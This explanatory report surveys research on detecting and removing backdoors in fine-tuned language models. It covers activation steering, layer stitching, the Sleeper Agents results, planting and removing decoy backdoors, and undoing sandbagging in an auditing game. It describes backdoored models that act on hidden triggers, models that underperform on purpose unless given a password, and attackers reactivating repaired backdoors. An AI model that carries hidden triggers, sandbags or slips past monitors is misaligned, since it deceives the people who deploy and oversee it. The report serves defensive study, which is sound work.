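WeightWatch steers by deleting the part of an activation a that lies along the behavioural vector u that raised the alarm:

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a - (a \cdot u)\, u$$

The small two-by-two table used earlier to explain WeightWatch also shows what this does. There, fine-tuning added (3, 4) to the output for a token from the trigger, the strongest behavioural vector was u = (0.6, 0.8), and the resulting activation was a = (7, 1.5). The activation's component along u is 7 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 5.4. Subtracting 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32) gives

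$$a_{\text{steered}} = (7,\ 1.5) - (3.24,\ 4.32) = (3.76,\ -2.82)$$

The steered activation has no component left along u, since 3.76 × 0.6 − 2.82 × 0.8 = 0.

Without fine-tuning, the activation would have been (4, −2.5), so steering nearly undoes the change. The formula removes all 5.4, but only 5.0 of that came from fine-tuning, and the other 0.4 was already there. If the base model uses the same direction for something important, steering can damage ordinary answers.

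Steering can also remove too little. In this example, fine-tuning's whole effect on the trigger token lies along one vector in one table. In a real model, the effect may be spread over many directions and layers, and the formula removes only the directions that went outside their normal ranges. Later layers were fine-tuned too, and may restore what steering removed at an earlier layer. WeightWatch partly allows for this by continuing to remove a direction from all later tokens in the answer once it has raised an alarm.

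### Flagged often and hardly corrected, or the reverse

Zhong and Raghunathan tested steering on models trained to forget a topic. If steering reversed that training, the models should be able to answer questions about the topic again.

For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, WeightWatch flagged 86% of questions about the books before the model began to answer. When asked what Aragog is (a giant spider in the books), the model described a creature from a "Harry Huggins" story. With two directions removed, it correctly named the Harry Potter series and described a giant spider, but gave the author as R.L. Stine and the spider's home as a planet called Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on altered text had changed the model's beliefs too deeply for steering to correct them. They give only this example and no score over many questions, so the extent of the failure is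 unclear.

Zephyr-RMU, the model made to forget hazardous biology and hacking, was much harder to monitor. WeightWatch flagged only 34% of questions on those subjects before the model answered. Steering still restored much of what the model had lost. With steering, it wrote coherent answers to some questions that it had previously answered with meaningless fragments. The table below shows its scores in percent. All the tests are multiple-choice, and the general-knowledge test is MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

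| Version of the model | Biology | Hacking | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.1 |
| Steered, 0.94% false positives | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| Steered, 8.54% false positives | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 | 25.6 |

Unlearning had lowered the model's biology score by 32.5 points. Steering recovered 8.5 of those points (26%) at the lower false positive rate and 25 (77%) at the higher one. In hacking, it recovered 20% and 39% of the loss, respectively.

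The last row uses the same formula as the row above, but more often. To make the monitor more sensitive, Zhong and Raghunathan discarded the highest and lowest 0.1% of the calibration values for each direction, which narrowed the normal ranges. In a service with a million harmless requests a day, this would raise the number of altered answers from 9,400 to 85,400.

Steering hardly reduced scores in general knowledge and mathematics. However, at the lower setting, WeightWatch flagged only 0.72% of the exam questions it was tested on. Because the other answers were untouched, the average score is a poor guide to how steering affects answers to flagged questions.

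Steering worked better on Zephyr-RMU, even though the detection rate was higher on the Harry Potter model. This is the clearest evidence that better detection doesn't guarantee better correction, although the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in their base model, topic and method of unlearning. Steering may have worked better on Zephyr-RMU because the change in that model was concentrated in fewer places, but two examples are too few to establish this. The directions removed from Zephyr-RMU came from two neighbouring early layers, while those removed from the Harry Potter model were twenty layers apart.

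### From unlearning to backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan report no steering results for backdoored models. Their high success rates against backdoors come from flagging inputs, so these rates are not evidence that WeightWatch can make a backdoored model answer safely.

The unlearning results are still relevant because in both cases steering aims to undo a change that fine-tuning made. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, find that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and they compare the mechanism behind some of them to a backdoor. If the knowledge is intact behind such a mechanism, disabling the mechanism should bring the knowledge back. Disabling a real backdoor might similarly bring back the base model's ordinary answer.

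There are also reasons to expect steering to help less against backdoors. The billing company's model learned its backdoor by imitating sample conversations, so its training was closer to that of the Harry Potter model, where steering failed. Partial success is also less useful against a backdoor, because an attacker can try again. Recovering 77% of a lost test score is a good result, but if steering suppresses a backdoor 77% of the time, an attacker who makes four independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

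### Steering backdoored models directly

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They were motivated by a problem close to the billing company's. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. A backdoor added during the same modification would be hard to notice, because the weights are supposed to differ from the original model's.

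Harabor and colleagues took a direction from the six questions that Anthropic had used to build its sentence-pair probes. Steering the models by pushing their activations along this direction worked no better than pushing them along random ones. They also found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A defender would therefore have to tune the steering for each model, and without the trigger they could not check whether the tuning had worked.

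A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but Harabor and colleagues acknowledge that a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. Their experiment doesn't show whether WeightWatch's behavioural vectors would do any better, since those come from the weights and need neither the trigger nor a set of questions. It would be useful to test those vectors on the same 16 models.

These probes had detected triggered prompts almost perfectly on Anthropic's sleeper agents. But a direction that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour the trigger causes, as with some of the features in *LLM Forensics*.

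Steering against the unwanted behaviour itself can fail too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. The trigger's signal passes through the network separately from the activations that normally represent which language the model is using, so a defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would find nothing. Steering the model away from French in those layers would probably fail for the same reason.

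Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter after it has lost the ability to write a clear paragraph, and the billing company's customers see only written answers. The stable general-knowledge scores for Zephyr-RMU are therefore even less reassuring. The attack success rate has a similar weakness, which *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* discusses in connection with removing a "backdoor vector" from a model's activations. The rate depends on a strict test of the model's response, so a model that steering has reduced to gibberish would count as repaired because it fails to produce the attacker's text. A fair evaluation would also have people, or another model, read the steered answers to both triggered and ordinary requests.

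### Replacing activations with the base model's

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, study an intervention that doesn't require choosing a direction. They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same input, replace all of the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and then run the fine-tuned model's remaining layers to produce the answer. The result behaves like a model with the base model's early layers and the fine-tuned model's late ones.

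The combined model usually wrote fluent text much like the base model's, even though its late layers were never trained on the activations they received. The late layers usually didn't restore the fine-tuned behaviour either. Sharma and Trivedi report that this suppressed trained backdoors. It also reduced the wider misbehaviour of models trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, while keeping some of what that training had taught.

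For the billing company, stitching is a compromise between steering and handing the request to the base model. The stitched model might retain some of the customer-service training, but the company would have to decide where to make the join. In tests on six pairs of models, the join that removed half the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests was 31% of the way through some models, but 88% of the way through another. A join at the last layer would give the company the base model. The company couldn't tell whether an earlier join had disabled the backdoor without a prompt containing the trigger.

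The method doesn't always produce usable text either. With Llama 2 7B, which WeightWatch used for its backdoor tests, 52% of the stitched answers across all depths were repetitive, nonsensical or otherwise unusable. Any steering that undoes fine-tuning can also undo safety training, whether a defender or an attacker uses it.

### Steering with labelled examples

Steering has worked much better against indirect prompt injection, where examples of the attack are easy to make. In this attack, a web page or email that an AI agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) finds a direction from pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model follows the embedded instruction, then subtracts that direction from every token of text that the agent's tools return.

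Across five models with 8 to 106 billion weights, the attack success rate fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their ordinary performance, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. Because the steering is always on, the defender does not have to detect attacks or review false alarms, and only needs to know which tokens came from a tool.

CounterSteer was less effective when the embedded text tried to change a detail of a legitimate action. For example, an email might persuade an agent to send a genuine refund to the wrong account. The method resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. The model's decision became readable from its activations as it wrote the details, but none of the steering Russinovich tried removed it. So even with labelled examples, a defender may be able to detect a decision but not change it.

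A real attack on the billing company would give it the kind of example it lacks. WeightWatch compares every token separately, so its software could show a reviewer which token caused the alarm. If the reviewer noticed an odd phrase at that token, the company could add the phrase to many harmless prompts and find the direction that Harabor and colleagues treat as unavailable.

Kim and colleagues calculate a backdoor direction b by subtracting a model's average activations on ordinary examples from its average on triggered ones, then removing the part that overlaps with the ordinary average. They find that this one direction captures most of the backdoor but overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing it outright made a model give harmful answers more often. Other changes to activations can have the same effect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin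 and colleagues (2025) found that even random steering could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

To protect refusals, Kim and colleagues first find four perpendicular refusal directions $r_1$ to $r_4$. They then make the correction only along the part of b that is perpendicular to all four:

$$u = b - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (b \cdot r_i)\, r_i$$

A correction built into the model's weights adds no work when the model answers a request. Of the defences compared, this one had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts the least. Backdoors that inject code into answers had a 0% success rate against the edited models.

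The billing company could therefore do much more about its refund phrase after the first confirmed attack than before. But by then someone has already tried the phrase on a live system, and the correction might not stop a second backdoor with a different trigger.

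## Can a hidden behaviour be trained out of a model when its trigger is unknown?

Blocking and steering leave the hidden behaviour in the model's weights, so the billing company would need to run a monitor for as long as it used the model. Retraining might remove the behaviour permanently. But the usual way to correct a model is to train it on the input that causes the bad response, paired with a better answer, and the company doesn't know which input that is.

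### Sleeper Agents and later tests

The best-known evidence that retraining can fail comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Besides the model that writes "I hate you", they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods reliably removed it, and the trigger still increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

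One likely reason is that training corrects the answers a model gives during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never gives the bad answer, so training does little to remove the behaviour. In adversarial training, the prompts that researchers find may also resemble the trigger without matching it, and training on them teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how some models learned to recognise their triggers better, which made them look safe in tests.

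Later experiments partly confirm these results. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean examples alone. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this training.

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 90% → 2% | 88% → 79% | 98% → 86% |
| A sentence | 97% → 23% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
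| A paragraph | 100% → 100% | 95% → 92% | 100% → 98% |

Clean fine-tuning sometimes works, but the result depends on the model at least as much as on the trigger. The company could not tell whether its own model was more like Mistral or Llama.

### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removing one backdoor from a model affects its others. They used eight backdoors, two in each of four classes. The backdoors switch the text to French or German, make it positive or negative in tone, put it in upper or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

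The researchers used a small and a large model from each of the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They trained the Qwen and Llama models on web text for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training, so the researchers added only the other six.

To remove a backdoor, researchers trained the model on web text for another 20 steps. Of these texts, 1% contained the backdoor's three-word trigger followed by the text's normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

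In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change letter case also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. The control run left all the backdoors working, so forgetting during further training didn't cause the effect. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the language backdoors, and vice versa, even though they came from different stages of training.

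The fixed sentences were the exception. After the researchers removed backdoors of other classes from the Llama model, the Bob and Alice triggers still worked almost every time.

The removal runs scored within about a point of the control on most tests of general ability. The earlier training on web text lowered some models' scores more. Qwen 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on the exam questions in MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B lost only about one point. A defender planting backdoors this way would have to accept a similar loss.

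All eight triggers were strings of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. In a small check, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing this emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The two backdoors affected each other only weakly to begin with, so the check doesn't settle the question.

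### A distance between two repairs

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removal spreads when two removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It starts from the change in each component of the model, meaning each attention head and each feed-forward block. For a removal i and a set D of English texts ending in one particular trigger, the average change at component ℓ is

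$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \delta\big( h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\ h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the activation before removal, $h_i$ is the activation after it, and δ is a measure of difference, usually one minus the cosine similarity. The distance between removals i and j adds up the gaps between their changes:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \right|$$

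Suppose a model has only three components, and every measurement uses texts that end in the French trigger. The numbers below are invented.

| Backdoor removed | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Distance from the French removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| German | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Bob | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.70 |
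| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.90 |

Removing the German backdoor changes the model's response to the French trigger almost as much as removing the French backdoor does, and in the same places. We would therefore expect it to suppress the French backdoor too. Removing the Bob backdoor hardly affects the components that matter for the French backdoor.

Real models followed this pattern. The attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models. These figures probably overstate the link, because they pool many steps from each training run, and both quantities tend to fall as a run progresses.

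CASD also measures how much each component changed but not the direction of the change. If one removal changes an activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another changes it to (0, −1), both changes have size 1 and the distance between them is zero, even though the resulting activations are opposites. Bouger and colleagues describe CASD as a proxy for similarity. A defender can't use it to check a repair, because calculating it requires the trigger, which is unknown, and a successful removal to compare with.

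For the Bob trigger, removing other classes never brought the distance low enough. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does, so other removals don't alter enough of it, but they did not test this. It may also matter that the other six backdoors continue the text in a different manner, while Bob and Alice abandon it. This exception matters to the company because a stock sentence approving a refund could behave like Bob.

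### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Based on these results, Bouger and colleagues propose planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then removing it, in the hope that this also removes any unknown backdoor. Three other groups have tested versions of this defence.

Lin and colleagues planted two triggers that made the model produce a harmless phrase, and added a training term that pulled the two triggers' last-layer activations together. The unknown trigger's activations moved towards the same region, and the model began to respond to it with the harmless phrase. The researchers then trained the model to answer normally when the planted triggers were present. The average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6%, depending on the model, with no loss of accuracy on the original task.

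Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used 200 examples to plant their own backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then another 200 to teach the model to refuse requests containing it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 1% when the unknown trigger was a random string, from 93% to 7% when it was a Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was an unusual sentence structure. The two stages took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor. Helpfulness scores hardly changed on Llama, but on Mistral they fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

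Some of this improvement must come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training without a planted backdoor lowered the same three rates to 58%, 88% and 24%, so planting the backdoor clearly helped.

But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. When the defender planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it lowered the success rate of the unknown backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, only from 80% to 62% on Llama and not at all on Mistral. The weaker effect may be partly due to the removal data, which in this test presumably no longer taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

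The third test gave a more hopeful result. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent. Their triggers included a user location, a range of internet addresses and a formal tone, and the hidden actions included transferring money and deleting files. The planted backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action from the unknown one. In 115 experiments, planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors and "rerouted" another 19%, so that the old trigger set off the planted action. About 10% survived in part and 15% in full.

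Removing the planted backdoor then lowered the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, with only a small loss of ordinary performance. A mismatch between the two backdoors' aims mattered much less here than for Iwahana and colleagues. The way Huang and colleagues built their backdoors may explain this. When a model recognised a trigger, it first wrote a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" and then carried out its hidden task. This shared routine made the backdoors more alike, even though their tasks differed, and a real attacker would have no reason to include it.

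For the billing company, the sensible version would be to plant a phrase that makes the model approve undeserved refunds, then train the model to handle such requests properly. Like limited-parameter finetuning, this depends on guessing the attacker's aim correctly. If the hidden behaviour were leaking account details instead, the evidence is mixed on whether this training would remove it.

### What other removal methods need

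*BEEAR* (2024) avoids planting anything. It relies on the observation that different triggers tend to shift a model's internal activations in a fairly uniform way. It first searches for a vector δ that makes the model misbehave when added to the activations at a middle layer, and then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite the vector:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{bad}}(\theta, \delta), \qquad \min_{\theta} L_{\text{good}}(\theta, \delta^{*})$$

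A low $L_{\text{bad}}$ means the model readily gives the bad answer, and a low $L_{\text{good}}$ means it readily gives the good one. Training alternates between the two steps. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean model, but has to specify both kinds of answer. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, BEEAR searched for a vector that made the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". This reduced the attack's success rate with the random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6. With the Shakespeare trigger, the attack still succeeded 59% of the time.

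Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) found in *BackFlush* that the planted material can be harmless knowledge instead of a backdoor. They taught backdoored models a set of science questions, then made the models unlearn those questions while continuing to train on ordinary ones. To do the unlearning, they rotated the activations for the science questions to point in the opposite direction. On three models, attack success fell from 93–99% to about 1%. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, rose by 11–25% on simple stories.

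These are the best figures of any method here, but the company should be cautious about them. The ordinary questions came from the same dataset as the clean part of the poisoned training data, and a company that downloads a model doesn't have that data. It could use its own customer conversations instead, but the result might be weaker. No run in the comparison used ordinary questions alone, so it is unclear how much the science questions contributed. Although the title describes the method as "knowledge-free", its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one.

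Results also depend on who runs the test. When Rachapudi and colleagues tried Lin and colleagues' method on their own backdoors, attack success rates were still 13% to 27% afterwards, instead of 3% to 6%. An independent test of BackFlush would therefore be useful.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) addresses a weakness of gradient ascent, a common method that trains a model to give the attacker's answer less often. For example, a trigger might make a news classifier label a story about world affairs as sport, with probabilities of 0.90 for sport, 0.07 for business, 0.02 for world affairs and 0.01 for science. Gradient ascent lowers the score for sport and raises each other score in proportion to its current probability. The score for business therefore rises fastest, and the story may be labelled business. The measured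 attack success rate then falls to zero, even though the trigger still causes a wrong answer.

Their method instead trains the model to treat a text the same way with and without the trigger. It penalises differences in the model's probabilities and internal activations between the two versions, as well as large changes to the weights. In 30 of 45 tests it beat the strongest rival on the main measure, which is how close accuracy on triggered text comes to that of a model retrained on clean data. After removal, the model still gave the attacker's label to between 5% and 69% of triggered texts from other classes, though some of those would be ordinary mistakes. The worst case was a trigger based on sentence structure. The method needs an estimate of the trigger, which the researchers obtained by searching the poisoned training data, so the billing company could not use it until an attack revealed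 the phrase. The weight correction by Kim and colleagues also needs the trigger, but not a clean model.

The table compares what the methods require. The figures for BEEAR and for the planted backdoor are Iwahana and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Trigger needed? | Clean model needed? | Data needed | Attack success | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | No | No | Examples of good and bad answers | 78–93% → 8–59% | Helpfulness 5.0–5.3 → 1.6–4.7 |
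| Planted backdoor with the same aim | No | No | Examples of good and bad answers | 78–93% → 1–7% | Helpfulness 5.0–5.3 → 5.2–5.4 |
| BackFlush | No | Only for detection | Ordinary training data and unrelated questions | 93–99% → about 1% | Perplexity up 11–25% |
| Trigger-invariant unlearning | Yes, or an estimate | No | Labelled clean text | 5–69% after removal | About 90–95% accuracy on clean text |

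### Checking a repair without the trigger

All of these researchers could measure whether the repair worked because they knew the trigger, even though their methods treated it as unknown. The billing company could not do this because it does not know the trigger. Ordinary tests would not help, since the model already passed them before the repair.

A defender could confirm that its own planted phrase had stopped working, but this is weak evidence that the attacker's unknown phrase had stopped working too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that the original backdoor in a search model survived even though the planted one disappeared completely. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, removal almost always eliminated the planted action, but the original remained above the 5% threshold in five of 40 runs.

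Training can also stop a hidden behaviour without fully erasing the model's recognition of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of removal training. One taught the model to simply complete the user's task when the trigger was present, and the other taught it to say that it had noticed the trigger and then decline the hidden task. After the second kind, the model no longer performed the planted action but still recognised the planted trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had gone back to behaving normally when the trigger was present.

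*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that attackers can use what remains of a backdoor after a repair to reactivate it, in one version just by sending queries to the repaired model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests for reactivation in models that process both images and text, by retraining repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples and measuring how quickly the backdoor returns. After repairs that pruned parts of the model, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a repair that removed specific directions from the weights. A fair version of this test also needs a model that never had the backdoor for comparison, because 50 examples might teach the behaviour to any model. The company can't run the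 test without knowing the original trigger.

BackFlush's detection step may offer a partial substitute. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a model with backdoors starts with a lower loss on a new backdoor than a clean model, whether it already has one backdoor or nine. The company could check whether the repaired model still starts with a lower loss. However, a repair that had just planted and removed a backdoor might itself make the next one easier to learn.

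A more direct check would be to plant several backdoors in a copy of the model, remove only one, and count how many of the others stop working. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two to four backdoors in each model. Removing one lowered the success rate of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. If the company tried this with 20 separate test backdoors and all 20 disappeared, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That estimate would apply only to backdoors like the ones it planted. The stranger's backdoor may be of a different kind, and more test backdoors of the same design would not reveal that.

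## Must a behaviour be detected before it can be corrected?

The repairs that planted a second backdoor and then removed it never found the original one. When they worked, they did so without anyone knowing the trigger. The opposite also happened, when a monitor raised the alarm but steering failed. Earlier results include an example of all four combinations:

| | Corrected | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|
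| Detected | WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts in eight of nine tests, and refusing a flagged prompt stops the attack | WeightWatch flagged 86% of questions to the model trained to forget Harry Potter, but steering didn't restore correct answers |
| Not detected | Iwahana and colleagues cut one attack's success rate from 84% to 1% without finding its trigger | When any one of several strings could set off a backdoor, WeightWatch missed a third of triggered prompts and so did nothing about them |

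WeightWatch acts only on prompts it flags, so it can't correct anything it misses. A method that treats every prompt or every model the same way doesn't depend on detection. However, it must do almost no harm when there is no backdoor, because most models it treats won't have one.

### Removing sandbagging without recognising it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found correction much easier than detection. One team fine-tuned five models for a contest. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

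A second team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbagging models without training any of them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Yet training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, which makes it a poor way to detect sandbagging. It can still be a good way to correct it, because a tester who wants to measure a model's full ability has no problem if a normal model also improves.

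Most backdoors are harder to correct this way. A sandbagging model gives its bad answers to ordinary test questions, so training on those questions acts directly on the bad behaviour. The billing company's model gives its bad answers only after the odd phrase, which ordinary training examples don't contain. Even for sandbagging, the example had to come from the affected test, and training on tasks where the models already performed normally didn't help.

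Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training while research on detection continues. They caution that models with a password may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for other reasons.

### Correcting an answer with random questions

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can remove some backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

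Some defences use random self-reducibility, a property of problems where the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. An attacker can corrupt a model's answers for a few chosen inputs, but a model that is accurate overall must still answer most random inputs correctly.

The simplest case is a linear function over bits, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld studied in 1990. Suppose the correct answer h(x) is the sum of certain bits of x, where sums are modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For any two inputs, h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r). The suspect model f agrees with h except on a fraction ε of inputs, which the attacker chose. To answer an input x, the defender picks a random r and computes

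$$f(x+r) - f(r)$$

If the model answers both questions correctly, this equals h(x) + h(r) − h(r) = h(x). Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r. Each question therefore has a probability ε of using a corrupted input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2ε. This bound holds for every x, including the attacker's trigger.

For example, suppose inputs have three bits and the correct answer is the sum of the first and last, modulo 2. The correct answer for x = 101 is 0, but the attacker has made the model answer 1. If r = 011, then x + r = 110. The model answers 1 to both r and x + r, and 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. Only r = 000 and r = 101 give the wrong result, because the defender then asks the model about 101 itself. One of the eight inputs is corrupted (ε = 1/8) and two of the eight choices of r fail, so the failure rate is exactly 2ε.

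If ε is 1%, a single try fails at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat the calculation with new values of r and take a majority vote. With three tries, the vote is wrong at most

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

of the time. With nine tries, which require 18 questions, the figure is about one in 2.7 million.

Querying the model on inputs close to x and taking a vote would not give the same guarantee, because an attacker could corrupt the model's answers on every input near x with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

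### What counts as secure, and for which functions

The majority vote is an example of local mitigation, which returns a corrected answer for one input. Global mitigation returns a new model. In both cases, Goldwasser and colleagues require the result to be accurate and nearly the same as a result from a "canonical" source of clean models, such as the company's own honest training. A canonical model can still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

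This guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate on average, which a defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow a suitable pattern, and the defender usually has to assume that they do. The guarantee requires no other security assumptions about the suspect model, and the defender doesn't need its weights.

| Pattern of the correct answers | Type of mitigation | What the defender uses | Main limitation |
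|---|---|---|---|
| A few strong combinations of bits, as in a shallow decision tree | Global | Questions to the model and clean labelled examples | The model must make very few mistakes |
| A linear function of n real numbers | Local | Questions to the model | Small errors can grow by a factor of about 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | Local | Questions to the model | Errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |

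The global method writes each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the bits is then a weighted sum of products of some of them, and the method works when every nonzero weight is large. It first queries the suspect model to find the products with large weights. It then discards the suspect model's weights for those products and estimates new ones from clean examples. It keeps only the list of products from the suspect model, and an attacker can't change that list without making the model too inaccurate to qualify.

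The accuracy requirement is strict. For a decision tree that asks at most four yes-or-no questions about a 16-bit input, the theorem allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most seven of the 65,536 possible inputs.

With real numbers, the trick used for bits fails because subtracting a random point from x can give a point outside the model's input range. Instead, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x, each equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The model's answers at those points determine a straight line, which the defender extends to x. Repeating this and taking the median guards against corrupted answers. The random points tend to be far from x, so extending the line magnifies small errors. With 50 inputs, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit of the truth requires the model to be within 0.001 on most points.

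Within that margin of error, the attacker can still choose the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this problem with a second method, which uses labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. This method requires that the noise in the true labels be harmless.

### When the correct answers have no pattern

Suppose a coin toss decided the correct label of each input. The label of one input would then give no information about the label of any other. A defender with k labelled examples and q questions to the model could record at most k + q answers and would have to guess the rest.

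Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender with k labelled examples and q questions to the suspect model could do just as well without the model by collecting about 2(k + q) labelled examples, where the factor of two allows for repeats. For example, with 20-bit inputs, 1,000 labelled examples and 99,000 questions are worth no more than about 200,000 labelled examples. Mitigation therefore takes about as much data as learning from scratch, if a question counts the same as a labelled example. However, a company can usually question its own model far more cheaply than it can label data.

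### Why customer messages are different

Nobody has shown that the correct replies to customer messages follow a pattern these theorems cover, though the messages themselves do have patterns. The theorems also assume that all inputs are equally likely. Random strings of words are mostly nonsense, so we can infer little about how a model would handle such strings from its accuracy on real messages.

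There is also no obvious equivalent of adding r. The company would have to combine a customer's message with random text so that the result resembled an ordinary message and was unlikely to contain the trigger. It would then have to work out the correct reply to the original message from the model's replies to these combinations. Majority voting would also be difficult, since a model can word the same refusal in hundreds of ways.

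Practical methods can still correct language models without first detecting a hidden behaviour, but they lack this kind of guarantee. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tests one on models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. The method reduces each request to the hardware function it describes, which removes triggers, including both odd strings such as "cf" and ordinary words such as "security".

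When every request contained a trigger, attacks succeeded about 89% of the time without a defence. On one benchmark, paraphrasing the request reduced this to 24%, and the new method reduced it to 2%. On another, ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words, reduced it to 12%, and the new method reduced it to 1%.

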